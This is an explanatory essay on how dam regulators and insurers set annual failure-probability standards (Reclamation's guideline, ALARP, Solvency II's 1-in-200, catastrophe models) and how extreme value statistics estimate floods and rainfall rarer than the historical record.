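The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams. Its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) quote the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff's warning that basing standards on risks people were forced to accept means "enshrining the injustices of the past in prescriptions of the future". FERC adds that few recent American dam failures have killed anyone, and that people may no longer tolerate risks they tolerated 40 years ago.

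### Estimating the risk from one dam

The analysis begins with a list of the ways in which the dam could fail. For each one, engineers write a short account of how the dam would get from normal operation to an uncontrolled release of water, naming the places where each stage would happen. They then break the account into an event tree, a chain of steps in which each step's probability assumes that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the steps gives the yearly chance of failing in that way:

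*P*(failure) = *P*(*E*₁) × *P*(*E*₂ given *E*₁) × … × *P*(*E*ₙ given all earlier steps)

The first step is usually a load, such as a flood or an earthquake, with a yearly probability. The other steps describe how the dam responds.

Suppose an earth dam stands above a small town. It could fail, for example, if water seeping through the foundation carried soil away until the dam collapsed.

| Step | Probability |
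|---|---|
| The reservoir reaches a level that speeds up the seepage | 0.1 a year |
| The water starts to carry soil away | 0.01 |
| No layer of sand or gravel traps the soil | 0.5 |
| The channel stays open and grows | 0.2 |
| Crews fail to stop it before the dam gives way | 0.3 |
| **Yearly chance of failing through seepage** | **0.00003** |

The dam could also fail in a flood. Each year there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that a flood runs over the top, and half of such floods would wear through the dam, so the yearly chance of failure from a flood is 0.00001. The other danger is an earthquake, with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of shaking strong enough to threaten the dam. The shaking would make the soil under the dam behave like a liquid in 20% of cases, and in a quarter of those the top of the dam would sink below the water, so the yearly chance of failure from an earthquake is also 0.00001.

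Next, engineers estimate how many people each failure would kill. Reclamation usually bases this estimate on how severe the flooding would be, how much warning people would get, and death rates from about 60 past floods. None of those floods involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so the agency sometimes uses computer simulations as well. For a failure during a flood, analysts count only the deaths beyond those the flood would have caused anyway.

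Multiplying each failure probability by the expected deaths, and adding up the results, gives the annualised life loss.

| Way of failing | Yearly chance | Deaths | Annualised life loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage | 0.00003 | 20 | 0.0006 |
| Flood over the top | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | 0.00001 | 150 | 0.0015 |
| **Total** | **0.00005 (1 in 20,000)** | | **0.0022** |

The earthquake accounts for a fifth of the chance of failure but about two-thirds of the expected deaths, because it would come without warning. The flood, the main hazard in the older method, accounts for about 5% of expected deaths. The total has no figure for deaths per failure because, as the Bureau of Reclamation puts it, a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner". Adding the probabilities double-counts years in which the dam would fail in more than one way, but with probabilities this small the error is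 negligible.

Most of the probabilities for the dam's response are expert judgements. A team starts from even odds, or from how often something has happened at other dams, and adjusts the figure according to the evidence it has listed. A facilitator challenges estimates that look unreasonable. Critics object that these judgements are fallible and that biases can distort the results. Reclamation replies that the estimates need not be precise, because an error of a factor of two or three should rarely change a decision when the numbers are only one part of the argument.

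### Reclamation's 2022 chart

Reclamation compares the results with a guideline on a chart of annualised failure probability against number of deaths. In the December 2022 version, the guideline is a single line. It is flat at 1 in 10,000 a year up to 10 deaths, slopes down to 1 in a million a year at 1,000 deaths, and is flat again beyond that. Along the slope, the annualised life loss is constant at 0.001 lives per year.

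| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline for the yearly chance of failure | Annualised life loss at the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The invented dam's total chance of failure, 1 in 20,000, is below the first part of the line. But its annualised life loss of 0.0022 is more than twice the 0.001 allowed on the slope, so the dam as a whole is above the guideline.

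The first part gives everyone downstream the same basic protection, however few people live there. To justify it, Reclamation divided the 2,854,838 deaths in the United States in 2019 by the population, which puts the average American's yearly chance of dying at about 0.009. That is 90 times the guideline, so living below a dam that just meets the guideline adds little to the average person's risk. The dam adds even less to most residents' risk, because past dam failures have typically killed only a few per cent of the people in the flooded area.

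This comparison uses the average person's chance of dying, but old people account for most deaths, so the same dam raises a child's risk by a much larger proportion. The comparison also covers only one hazard, and 90 hazards of this size would double the average person's chance of dying. The Dutch legal limit on the individual risk from flooding is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 a year.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough also depends on how many dams it covers. If all 360 of Reclamation's dams and dikes were exactly at that level, one would fail about every 28 years. Reclamation considered this rate and was comfortable with it. Across all 16,000 high-hazard dams in the country, the same probability would mean more than one failure a year.

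The sloping part holds dams to a higher standard if their failure could kill many people. Reclamation argues that society objects more to one disaster that kills 100 people than to 100 separate car crashes. But the slope keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so it gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 deaths counts the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10. Dutch engineers often use steeper societal-risk limits, which do give large disasters extra weight. Reclamation says the exact slope and the choice of 10 deaths as its starting point matter less than the principle of a higher standard.

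Reclamation justifies the floor at 1 in a million by saying that further spending on a single dam becomes uneconomic below that level. Without a floor, very safe dams above large populations would compete for money with dams that are far more likely to fail and easier to fix. In 2011 the agency had instead justified treating such dams separately on the grounds that estimates of events rarer than about 1 in a million a year are extremely uncertain. At that time it declined to set a level below which nobody need consider reducing the risk.

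Other organisations handle the same corner of the chart differently. Australia's committee on large dams set a floor of 1 in a million in 1994 and raised it in 2003 to 1 in 100,000, which it considered the lowest risk anyone could realistically assure. It said the only alternative for some old dams was to abandon them. The US Army Corps of Engineers requires close scrutiny of any structure with a failure probability of 1 in a million or less whose failure could kill 1,000 or more people, according to its *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019), which applies the approach to levees. FERC asks for a thorough review of the benefits and risks.

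The floor makes Reclamation's guideline more lenient for the worst disasters. At 10,000 deaths, it allows ten times the annualised life loss that the slope would, and the gap widens as the death toll grows. The reasons for the floor concern what engineers can estimate and what money can achieve, so they do not show that a 1 in a million chance of killing 10,000 people is acceptable in itself. Anyone extending the chart to AI disasters would have to decide whether those reasons still apply.

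### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a dam's risk is below the line, its owner is expected to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British safety regulation. The owner should reduce the risk further unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Until 2022, Reclamation applied ALARP mainly to dams with a very low chance of failure and a very high potential death toll. It now applies ALARP everywhere on the chart, with a stronger expectation of action where more people could die.

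FERC says that combining a line with ALARP balances equity and efficiency. Equity means that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, even if protecting them is expensive, while efficiency means spending money where it does the most good. FERC therefore expects owners to reduce any risk above its own line regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the line, it considers the cost of the work but not whether the owner can afford it, although it may allow the owner more time.

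Suppose the owner of the invented dam strengthens the foundation, and the chance that an earthquake liquefies the soil falls from 20% to 2%. The dam's annualised life loss drops from 0.0022 to 0.00085, just below the guideline. The owner then considers two more projects. A filter of sand and gravel would cost $1 million and almost eliminate the seepage risk, and a bigger spillway would cost $10 million and cut the flood risk tenfold. Both would last 50 years, and we ignore interest for simplicity.

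| | Filter | Bigger spillway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Reduction in annualised life loss | 0.00059 | 0.00009 |
| Cost per death prevented | $34 million | $2.2 billion |
| Ratio to a value of $10 million per life | 3.4 | 220 |

FERC reproduces Australian guidance on interpreting such ratios. For a risk just below the limit, the work is moderately justified if the ratio is between 2 and 10, and poorly justified if it is above 10. The filter is therefore worth serious consideration, while the cost of the spillway is grossly disproportionate. Under a rule based only on whether the dam could withstand a larger design flood, the owner could have had to build the spillway and missed the filter.

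FERC sets no required ratio. It also considers good engineering practice, the concerns of local people and whether the work would create new dangers. Reclamation relies even less on numbers, and describes practicable actions in terms such as "low-hanging fruit". But it does not let engineers leave out standard safety features because the estimated risk is low. When Reclamation modifies a dam because the risk is too high, it usually aims to reduce the risk to a tenth of the guideline, partly because more people may move in downstream and later studies may raise the estimates.

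### The dam safety case

The decision rests on a written argument called the dam safety case. It presents the risk estimates alongside the dam's design, construction, condition and past behaviour, and states how likely new information is to change the assessment. A good case can justify leaving a dam as it is for the time being when its risk is above the line, or working on a dam whose risk is below it. Reclamation says only that the justification for action increases above the line and decreases below it, and avoids the words "criteria" and "tolerable risk".

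The Bureau of Reclamation made the written case a requirement in 2011, after finding that its staff had gradually come to treat the line as a rigid rule, which its first guidelines had warned against. Staff recommended action if the best estimate was above the line and none if it was below, and they set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. But different teams had produced the estimates in different ways, and several dams that had seemed to need urgent work turned out to have much lower risks when engineers looked more closely. Along with the requirement, Reclamation introduced a five-level priority rating that also takes account of the dam's condition and the confidence in the estimates.

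Before any work, the invented dam's life loss was 2.2 times the guideline, which is within the factor of two or three that Reclamation regards as normal error. If the figure for soil liquefaction came from a few old boreholes, the sensible first step would be to drill new ones. If new tests confirmed that the soil was weak, the case for rebuilding the foundation would be strong. In the meantime, the owner could lower the reservoir or improve the warning system. A dam that showed signs of failing would get the highest priority, whatever its place on the chart.

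This flexibility makes decisions harder to check, because anyone can see whether a number is above a line, but it takes an expert to judge whether an argument for leaving it there is sound. The engineers who write the case also propose the decision, and the Bureau of Reclamation tells them to be "definitive, rather than balanced". A second opinion is therefore important, and Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter in a manual it shares with the Army Corps, calls for an independent group to review the draft analysis and the case.

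### Oroville and Edenville

A safety case can cover only recognised dangers. In February 2017 the main spillway at Oroville in California, the tallest dam in the United States, broke up while releasing water. Water had entered through cracks and joints in the concrete and lifted a slab, exposing poor rock that quickly washed away. Managers limited the flow down the damaged spillway, partly because debris in the river threatened to flood the power station. The lake then rose over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The hillside below began to erode so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The dam held, but reconstruction cost more than $1 billion.

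The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that a 2014 review had identified essentially both of these failures and ruled them out. The reviewers counted only a release of the reservoir as a failure, and they judged that neither event was likely to cause one. They also believed that the rock was good, although the original geology reports had recorded its poor condition. None of the reviewers was a spillway specialist, and the forensic team found no sign that anyone had thoroughly reviewed the spillway's design since it was built.

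The 2014 review was qualitative, the kind done before a numerical analysis. Calculating probabilities afterwards would not have helped, because an event tree leaves out whatever the reviewers have already dismissed. The investigators also doubted that a simple chain of events can represent a large dam properly. At Oroville, the danger came from the interaction of damaged concrete, weak rock, a threatened power station and the decisions people made under pressure. The investigators still considered the method useful, and probably adequate for most dams, but wanted the industry to compare it with methods used elsewhere. FERC's *After Action Panel Report* (2018) later recommended changes to the inspections done every five years and to the sessions in which engineers list possible failures.

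Reclamation responded by extending its analysis to incidents that would probably kill nobody directly but could be very disruptive or expensive. It ranks them by likelihood and economic cost, and has set no numerical guideline for them.

Edenville Dam in Michigan failed on 19 May 2020 in a way that engineers had not expected. The lake was about 3 feet above its previous high, set in 1929 (Water Power Magazine). According to *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022), part of the earth embankment suddenly lost its strength and collapsed, a process called static liquefaction. The water then destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to evacuate, and the damage exceeded $200 million.

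When the investigators first announced the cause, Landers (2021) reported that it would probably lead civil engineers to re-examine similar dams, because the failure was due to neither water flowing over the top nor erosion inside the embankment. In their final findings, the investigators still called the disaster "foreseeable and preventable" (Flesher, 2022). The embankment was weak because it had been improperly built, and a comprehensive review of it could probably have prevented the failure (Landers, 2022).

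If an analysis leaves out a way that a dam could fail, the calculated probability will be too low. Historical failure rates are a useful check because they include failures from every cause, foreseen or not. An estimate of 1 in a million a year implies that a dam is about 80 times safer than the average established dam in the 1998 studies. A modern, well-built dam may be that safe, but experience could hardly confirm it. If each of Reclamation's 360 dams and dikes had a 1 in a million chance of failing each year, the agency would wait about 2,800 years on average for the first failure.

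## How insurers and reinsurers choose 1 in 200 and 1 in 250

An insurer's standard limits the chance that the company can't pay its customers, whereas a dam owner's limits the danger to people downstream. Holding more capital doesn't reduce the number of houses a storm destroys, and the rule doesn't help people without insurance. This difference is one reason insurers can use a limit of 1 in 200 a year, which is fifty times more lenient than Reclamation's 1 in 10,000 for dams.

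Governments regulate insurers' solvency because customers pay premiums before they make claims, and few can judge whether the insurer will still be able to pay those claims. The European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007) adds that the interests of an insurer and its customers differ. Reinsurers have traditionally faced lighter rules because their customers are insurers, who understand the business.

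### Inside a catastrophe model

An insurer can't estimate its 1-in-200-year loss from its past claims, because it has a few decades of them at most, and the houses, prices and customers have changed. Darr and colleagues consider claims useful for short return periods but of limited value for extreme losses. For extremes, insurers use a catastrophe model, a computer program that simulates disasters and calculates what each would cost the company.

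The model starts with a catalogue of events, for example all the hurricanes in 10,000 simulated years. Modellers construct most of these storms from physics and the historical record, so that storms of each strength hit each stretch of coast about as often as scientists expect. For every storm, the model calculates the hazard at each insured address, such as the highest wind speed. It then looks up how much damage a wind of that speed does to the type of building there.

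Suppose a storm brings winds of 130 miles an hour to a wooden house that would cost $300,000 to rebuild. Winds that strong typically do damage equal to 20% of the rebuilding cost of a house like this, or $60,000. If the owner has agreed to pay the first $10,000, the insurer pays $50,000. The insurer's loss from the storm is the sum of its payments on all the houses, and its loss for a year is the sum of its losses from that year's storms. When the totals for 10,000 simulated years are ranked, the 50th largest is the 1-in-200-year loss and the 40th largest is the 1-in-250-year loss. The full ranking gives the exceedance curve.

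The curve's accuracy depends on the science behind it. According to Darr and colleagues, modellers typically update hurricane models every two years and models of other hazards much less often. They describe the science of severe thunderstorms as very young, although American thunderstorms account for about 43% of large insured losses worldwide. Their firm, Guy Carpenter, warns clients that other assumptions "could yield materially different results".

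American regulators nevertheless use the results directly. Under *Calculation of Catastrophe Risk Charge RCAT* (2025), from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, insurers report their modelled losses in the worst year in 50, 100, 250 and 500. The capital charge uses only the 1-in-100 figure, and only for hurricanes and earthquakes. It includes the full loss that remains after reinsurance, plus 1.8% of most of what reinsurers would owe, in case a reinsurer can't pay. If an insurer had a 1-in-100-year loss of $300 million and reinsurers covered $200 million of it, the charge would be $103.6 million.

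An insurer may use any of several approved commercial models, or combine them, but it must use the same modelling in its own risk management. To use its own model, it needs its regulator's permission. At least once every five years, it must also have that model validated and compare the results with those of an approved model.

### Andrew and Katrina

Most insurers adopted catastrophe models only after Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida south of Miami in August 1992. Before then, they relied largely on past claims to set prices and decide how much reinsurance to buy. Few strong hurricanes had struck Florida in the preceding decades, while the number and value of houses near the coast had grown greatly. Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion, far more than most had thought a single storm could, and several went bankrupt.

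A few firms were already selling catastrophe models. One of them, Applied Insurance Research, estimated within hours of Hurricane Andrew that losses could exceed $13 billion, which many in the industry found hard to believe. Andrew is therefore better evidence against extrapolating from past claims than against catastrophe models. Afterwards, Florida created a state fund to reinsure hurricane losses and an expert commission to vet the models that insurers use to justify their prices.

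Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, cost private insurers about $40 billion, and some early modelled estimates were far too low. The models dealt mainly with wind. Katrina's winds had weakened before it reached land, but it still pushed a huge surge of seawater ashore, and the levees in New Orleans gave way, which the models did not represent. Repairs also cost more than expected because so many owners needed builders and materials at once, an effect known as demand surge. Errors in insurers' own records made the estimates worse, as some insurers had entered floating casinos on the Mississippi coast as ordinary buildings on land.

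Current rules address several of these problems. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets standards for regulators around the world. Its *Insurance Capital Standard Calibration document* (2024) says that insurers should include storm surge and demand surge in the cost of a hurricane. The NAIC requires insurers to explain how they treated both, how they checked their data, and whether they locate each property by coordinates or only by zip code. These rules correct omissions that Katrina made obvious. If a model leaves out some other source of loss, its 1-in-200-year figure will still be too low, just as a dam's calculated risk is too low when engineers miss a way it could fail.

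### Where 99.5% came from

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, has applied since 2016. It requires an insurer to hold capital equal to its value at risk "subject to a confidence level of 99,5 % over a one-year period" (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, in the rulebook of EIOPA, the EU insurance authority). Value at risk here is the loss that the insurer has a 0.5%, or 1 in 200, chance of exceeding in one year. In slides for Irish actuaries, Tomlin and McCrossan (2009) quote the aim as ensuring that ruin occurs "no more often than once in every 200 cases".

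The 0.5% covers every quantifiable risk that could ruin the company, including a fall in share prices, a borrower's default, a wave of illness or a failure of internal controls, as well as a storm. It excludes bad strategy and damage to the company's reputation. A 1-in-200 year for the company is therefore different from a year with a 1-in-200 hurricane. An insurer that covers little coastal property might lose little in the hurricane, while another could be ruined by a moderate storm and a moderate stock market crash in the same year.

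The European Commission introduced the 99.5% standard in July 2005 as a working hypothesis and tested it on insurers' accounts the following year. It believed the figure corresponded roughly to a BBB credit rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with "good" capital. A stricter standard, perhaps equivalent to an A rating, would have protected customers better but raised insurers' costs and made it harder for them to compete abroad. A looser one would have had the opposite effects. The Commission concluded that 99.5% was an appropriate balance, but its argument did not include a calculation like van Dantzig's of where total costs would be lowest.

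The test also showed that insurers overall already held enough capital to meet the new requirement, although some small companies would have had to raise more. For non-life insurers, the requirement was nominally 2.5 to 4.5 times the old one, but the real increase was much smaller once the Commission allowed for changes in accounting. The Commission called these results provisional because the test was mainly about the design of the formula.

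Precedent may also have influenced the choice, as it did with the American 100-year flood. British guidance dated December 2006 already used a 99.5% confidence level over one year. Insurers could choose a longer period and a lower confidence level if they showed that the combination was comparable to that standard. The guidance is preserved in *INSPRU 7 Individual Capital Assessment*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial regulators.

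The Commission said the number could be understood to mean that a given insurer would fail once in 200 years, or that one insurer in 200 would fail each year. In a market of 1,000 insurers that all held exactly the minimum capital, five would fail in an average year. But a great storm or a financial crisis hits many insurers together, so decades with hardly any failures could be followed by dozens at once. Banking rules of the time used 99.9%, or 1 in 1,000, for the risk of bad loans and operational failures. Their defenders usually argued that the higher figure was needed to keep the financial system stable.

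The Insurance Capital Standard, which IAIS wrote for large international groups, has the same 99.5% one-year target. Its calibration shows how little data such a figure can be based on. For short-term medical insurance, IAIS collected about ten years of claims from each of several insurers and measured how much they varied from year to year. It chose a typical standard deviation of 8% of the average. It assumed that claims follow a normal distribution, multiplied the 8% by 2.58 to get the 1-in-200 level, an increase of about 21%, and rounded that down to 20%. Nobody had observed a 1-in-200 year, so the figure depends on the assumption that extreme years follow the same distribution as ordinary ones.

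Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that this makes the standard unscientific. Insurers typically have about 15 years of archived data, while a 200-year record would go back to when Europe was emerging from the Napoleonic Wars. In his view, insurers can learn nothing from small fluctuations about rare crises, which may have different causes. A stock market that falls by half might set off a panic and fall by 80%, or the authorities might suspend trading and stop the fall. Fitting a curve to ordinary years cannot show which would happen, and checking the result would take longer than a human lifetime.

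Catastrophe models partly escape this criticism, because they draw on the physics of storms and earthquakes as well as an insurer's claims. Frezal would answer that arguments about causes are no substitute for data. He is right that no one can verify a company's true chance of ruin nearly as precisely as "99.5%" suggests. But his argument doesn't rule out using the figure to compare companies. The FCA says a common confidence level lets the regulator treat companies consistently. A regulator can tell that one insurer has a thinner margin than another even if both probabilities are wrong.

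### Losses beyond the 1-in-200 year

Value at risk is the loss at which the worst 0.5% of years begin, so it doesn't measure how bad those years get. Tail value at risk does, because it is the average loss in those years. The two measures can differ greatly, as two invented insurers illustrate. One covers houses across a continent, and the other covers a single city in an earthquake zone. Each simulates 1,000 years, so the worst 0.5% is five years. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

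| | Continent | Single city |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-200-year loss (value at risk) | 100 | 100 |
| Losses in the five worst years | 110, 115, 120, 125, 130 | 150, 300, 550, 1,000, 2,000 |
| Average of those five years (tail value at risk) | 120 | 800 |
| Average shortfall with capital of 100 | 20 | 700 |

With $100 million of capital each, both companies meet a 99.5% value-at-risk rule and have a 1 in 200 chance of failing each year. But when the city insurer fails, its customers lose 35 times as much on average as the other company's customers do when it fails. A rule based on tail value at risk at the same confidence level would require the city insurer to hold $800 million and the other company $120 million.

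An insurer can also create such a gap through the reinsurance it buys. Suppose its 200-year loss is $400 million. It keeps the first $100 million and buys reinsurance for the next $300 million, so it needs only $100 million of its own money to cover that loss. In a year with losses of $700 million, the reinsurance runs out and the insurer must pay $400 million itself. A rule that tests only the 200-year loss gives it no reason to buy more cover.

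The Commission accepted that tail value at risk was the better measure in theory, but it chose value at risk, which most insurers and the banks already used and which is easier to understand and calculate. It also worried that model errors would distort tail value at risk, since that measure depends on the part of the curve that insurers know least about. If the city insurer's worst loss were $4 billion instead of $2 billion, its tail value at risk would jump from $800 million to $1.2 billion, while its value at risk would stay at $100 million. Value at risk is more stable here only because it ignores that loss. As a compromise, the Commission proposed letting insurers with their own models use another measure if it protected customers equally well.

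### What rating agencies test

Credit rating agencies publish opinions on whether an insurer can pay its debts and claims, and a company with a poor rating may struggle to find customers. Many of their tests use a return period of 250 years, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.6%. This return period is longer than the European figure, but it is also a convention.

AM Best, an agency that specialises in insurance, compares the capital a company has with the capital it would need at several confidence levels:

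score = (available capital − required capital) / available capital × 100

AM Best (2022) classes a score above 25 at the 99.6% level as "strongest", and one above 10 and up to 25 as "very strong". A company that has $1 billion in capital and would need $700 million scores 30. If it would need $850 million, it scores 15.

The agency also recalculates the score as if a disaster had just happened, because a weakened insurer still faces the following year's risks. In AM Best's *The Critical Function of Stress Testing* (2024), a sample company's score at 99.6% falls from 18 to −7, lowering its assessment two levels, from "very strong" to "adequate". AM Best typically tolerates a drop of one level after a natural catastrophe, or two for a strong company with enough financial flexibility.

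Another agency, S&P Global Ratings, assessed 20 large reinsurers in its 2026 report *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*. It estimated that all 20 would keep their scores for capital and earnings after a 1-in-100-year catastrophe loss, and that 19 would keep them after a 1-in-250-year loss. The 1-in-250-year loss would cost them 21% of their capital on average, after they had passed on about half of the original exposure to others.

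S&P also thinks the group could withstand a year in which insured catastrophe losses worldwide exceed $300 billion, compared with $107 billion in 2025. S&P assumes that these reinsurers bear about 20% of the total in the long run, or $60 billion of a $300 billion loss. It forecast that they would make about $51 billion in pre-tax profit in 2026 after $21.5 billion of catastrophe losses. Their income before catastrophe losses would therefore be about $72.5 billion, enough to cover the $60 billion if the 20% share holds and profits are as forecast.

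Libatique (2026), in *Global insurers retain capital in severe 1-in-250 catastrophe*, reports weaker results from S&P's test of a wider group, the 50 insurers and reinsurers with the largest exposure to natural catastrophes. After a 1-in-250-year loss, about 10% of them would have less capital than S&P normally expects for their rating. S&P also tested a 1-in-500-year loss, and estimated that only about 60% of the insurers in that test would still have enough. Capital that is sufficient for one return period can therefore be insufficient when the period doubles. An insurer that falls below the expected level might be downgraded, but would still be far from bankrupt.

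### Why a lenient standard can work

Insurers can accept a 1 in 200 chance of failure each year, which would be alarming for a dam above a city, partly because contracts cap their losses. A policy on a $300,000 house pays up to an agreed limit, however much damage the disaster does, and a reinsurance contract has a limit too. The insurer can add up these limits to find the most it could owe from the policies. Homeowners, businesses and governments bear the losses above the limits, and those losses have no cap.

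Insurers also spread their risks. A Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake are unlikely to happen in the same year, so a reinsurer that covers both needs less capital than two separate companies would. IAIS applies the same reasoning to different kinds of catastrophe. It assumes that natural disasters, pandemics, terrorist attacks and waves of credit losses are independent, and combines their capital charges by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For charges of $300 million, $100 million, $50 million and $50 million, this gives $324 million instead of $500 million. If a pandemic also caused a wave of bankruptcies, the combined charge would be too low.

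Lawsuits are harder to fit into this scheme. When IAIS tested the standard in 2015, insurers attributed 31% of their catastrophe losses to a liability scenario, in which they must pay for harm their customers caused to others. The final standard has no separate catastrophe charge for liability and instead relies on the general charge for future claims. Claims over damage caused by AI systems could fall into the same category.

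Reinsurance transfers losses but does not eliminate them. In the S&P test that Libatique reports, the 50 companies had a combined 1-in-250-year exposure of $430 billion before reinsurance and about $225 billion after it. Other reinsurers and outside investors would have to pay the difference. Those reinsurers may also have bought reinsurance, so a company's safety depends on whether firms further along the chain can pay.

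Most property insurance and reinsurance contracts last only a year, so companies can adjust when losses are higher than expected. They can raise prices, require customers to bear more of each loss, or stop selling in a dangerous area. Reinsurers raised prices and tightened their terms in early 2023. By 2026, after three years of catastrophe losses below what they had budgeted, prices were falling again. An insurer that leaves a coast reduces its own risk, but residents remain exposed and may now be uninsured. A dam owner can't withdraw in a similar way without lowering the reservoir or removing the dam.

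Finally, supervisors try to act before an insurer runs out of money. Risk.net's *Risk glossary* describes two thresholds in Solvency II, a soft limit at the 99.5% level and a lower minimum. An insurer that falls below the soft limit still has assets worth more than its debts, but it must give its supervisor a recovery plan and normally has six months to rebuild its capital. If it falls below the minimum and can't recover quickly, it loses its licence. An insurer that fails usually still has most of the money it owes, so its customers may get a large part of their claims paid.

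The one-year horizon depends on this kind of rescue. *A review of Solvency II* (Rae, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), a study by a group of British actuaries, points out that the rule assumes a weakened insurer can find new capital within 12 months, perhaps by selling itself to a stronger company. That is plausible when one company is in trouble, but when markets fall, many insurers have to raise money or sell risky assets at once, which can push prices down further and weaken other insurers. The group agreed unanimously that Solvency II had fallen short of its aim of making the financial system more stable. A disaster large enough to weaken most of the industry would also leave fewer companies able to rescue the rest.

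## Estimating events rarer than the record

Engineers often have to check a flood standard of 1 in 10,000 a year against a century or less of measurements. *Hydrologic Hazard Curve Estimating Procedures* (Swain, England and colleagues, 2004), a Bureau of Reclamation manual, puts the usual length of an American river record at 20 to 60 years. Even a full century has only a 1% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000-year flood. If the record does contain one, engineers can't tell from the measurements alone whether it was a 1-in-10,000-year flood or a 1-in-200-year flood. Rainfall statistics have the same problem. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, points out that the US government's rainfall atlas stops at the 1,000-year storm, although dams and nuclear sites often need estimates for rarer ones. Engineers therefore extend a curve beyond the data and look for older or more distant evidence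 to check it against.

### Fitting a curve to the extremes

The mathematics of that curve is called extreme value theory. Averages of many random quantities tend to follow the familiar bell curve, whatever the quantities are. Something similar is true of maxima. If hydrologists take the highest flow of each year, those yearly maxima tend to follow the generalised extreme value distribution. A. F. Jenkinson showed in 1955 that this one formula covers three types of curve that statisticians had treated separately, as *Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (2020) recounts. The chance that a year's maximum stays at or below a level *z* is:

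exp(−[1 + *ξ*(*z* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*))

The location *μ* sets where typical years lie, and the scale *σ* sets how much years vary. The shape *ξ* determines how quickly the chance of exceeding a level falls at very high levels, so it matters most for rare events.

When the shape is zero, the chance of exceeding a given height falls exponentially as the height rises, so every tenfold reduction in the annual exceedance probability adds the same height. Wemelsfelder found this pattern in the tides at Hook of Holland. With a shape of 0.2, each tenfold reduction adds about 1.6 times as much height as the one before, and there is no upper limit. With a shape of −0.2, each adds only about 0.6 times as much, and the heights approach an upper limit. *Extreme-value modelling for the significance assessment of periodogram peaks* (2012) sets out these three cases. Analysts usually find a negative shape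 for temperatures and a zero or positive one for rain, according to *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016), so the fitted distribution for rain usually has no upper limit to design for.

Using only yearly maxima wastes data. The highest flow of a dry year may be quite ordinary, while the second-highest flow of a wet year may be a serious flood that the analysis ignores. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives this as the reason for a second method, peaks over threshold, in which analysts keep every peak above some high level *u*. James Pickands showed in 1975 that if the threshold is high enough, the amounts by which peaks exceed it follow the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that such a peak exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is:

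(1 + *ξy*/*σ*ᵤ)^(−1/*ξ*)

The shape *ξ* is the same as for yearly maxima, but the scale *σ*ᵤ depends on the threshold. If a river rises above the threshold twice a year on average, and each of those peaks has a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching the top of a dam, the yearly chance of reaching the top is about 1 in 10,000.

The analyst has to choose a threshold high enough to keep ordinary floods from distorting the curve but low enough to leave more than a few peaks. One storm can also push a river over the threshold on several days running, and analysts have to count those days as a single event, which is called declustering. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) includes declustering among the adjustments the method needs.

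### A century of rain in Fort Collins

Both methods depend on the shape, which is uncertain even with a century of data. The public data set *fortmax* contains the heaviest daily rainfalls of each year from 1900 to 1999 at a gauge in Fort Collins, Colorado. Its documentation includes a fit to the two largest values from each year, with a location of 1.37 inches, a scale of 0.52 and a shape of 0.20. For comparison, a second curve with a shape of 0.10 stays close to the first in ordinary years if its location is 1.40 and its scale is 0.555.

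| Return period (years) | Wettest day, shape 0.20 (inches) | Wettest day, shape 0.10 (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 15.2 | 9.8 |

These curves are hard to tell apart with only a century of measurements. The first predicts an average of 29 years per century with a day above 2 inches, and the second predicts 30. Both predict about 8 years with a day above 3 inches. For 4 inches, the first predicts 3 years and the second predicts 2. With 100 yearly maxima, the standard error of the estimated shape is a little under 0.1, so the difference between the two curves' shapes is well within the normal error.

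But at the 10,000-year level, the first curve is more than 5 inches higher. If the town built its drains for 9.8 inches and the true shape parameter was 0.20, a day's rain would exceed their capacity about once in 1,400 years, seven times as often as intended.

A single year can shift the estimate noticeably, with no warning in the earlier record. A table in the files of the Colorado Department of Natural Resources compares the heaviest two-hour rainfall at Fort Collins with and without 1997, which had an exceptional storm. Based on the records for 1948 to 1996, the 100-year rainfall was 3.71 inches. Including 1997 raised it 18%, to 4.37 inches, but raised the 2-year rainfall only from 0.92 to 0.93 inches.

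### Lengthening the record

American federal agencies share a method for estimating flood probabilities, set out in Bulletin 17C, *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the latest in a series that began in 1967. It prescribes the log-Pearson Type III curve instead of one from extreme value theory, mainly so that every agency's figures are comparable. The curve's skew, a measure of how lopsided it is, has much the same role as the shape parameter in extreme value theory. The guidelines require at least 10 years of measurements, and generally call for other evidence as well when estimating floods rarer than 1 in 200.

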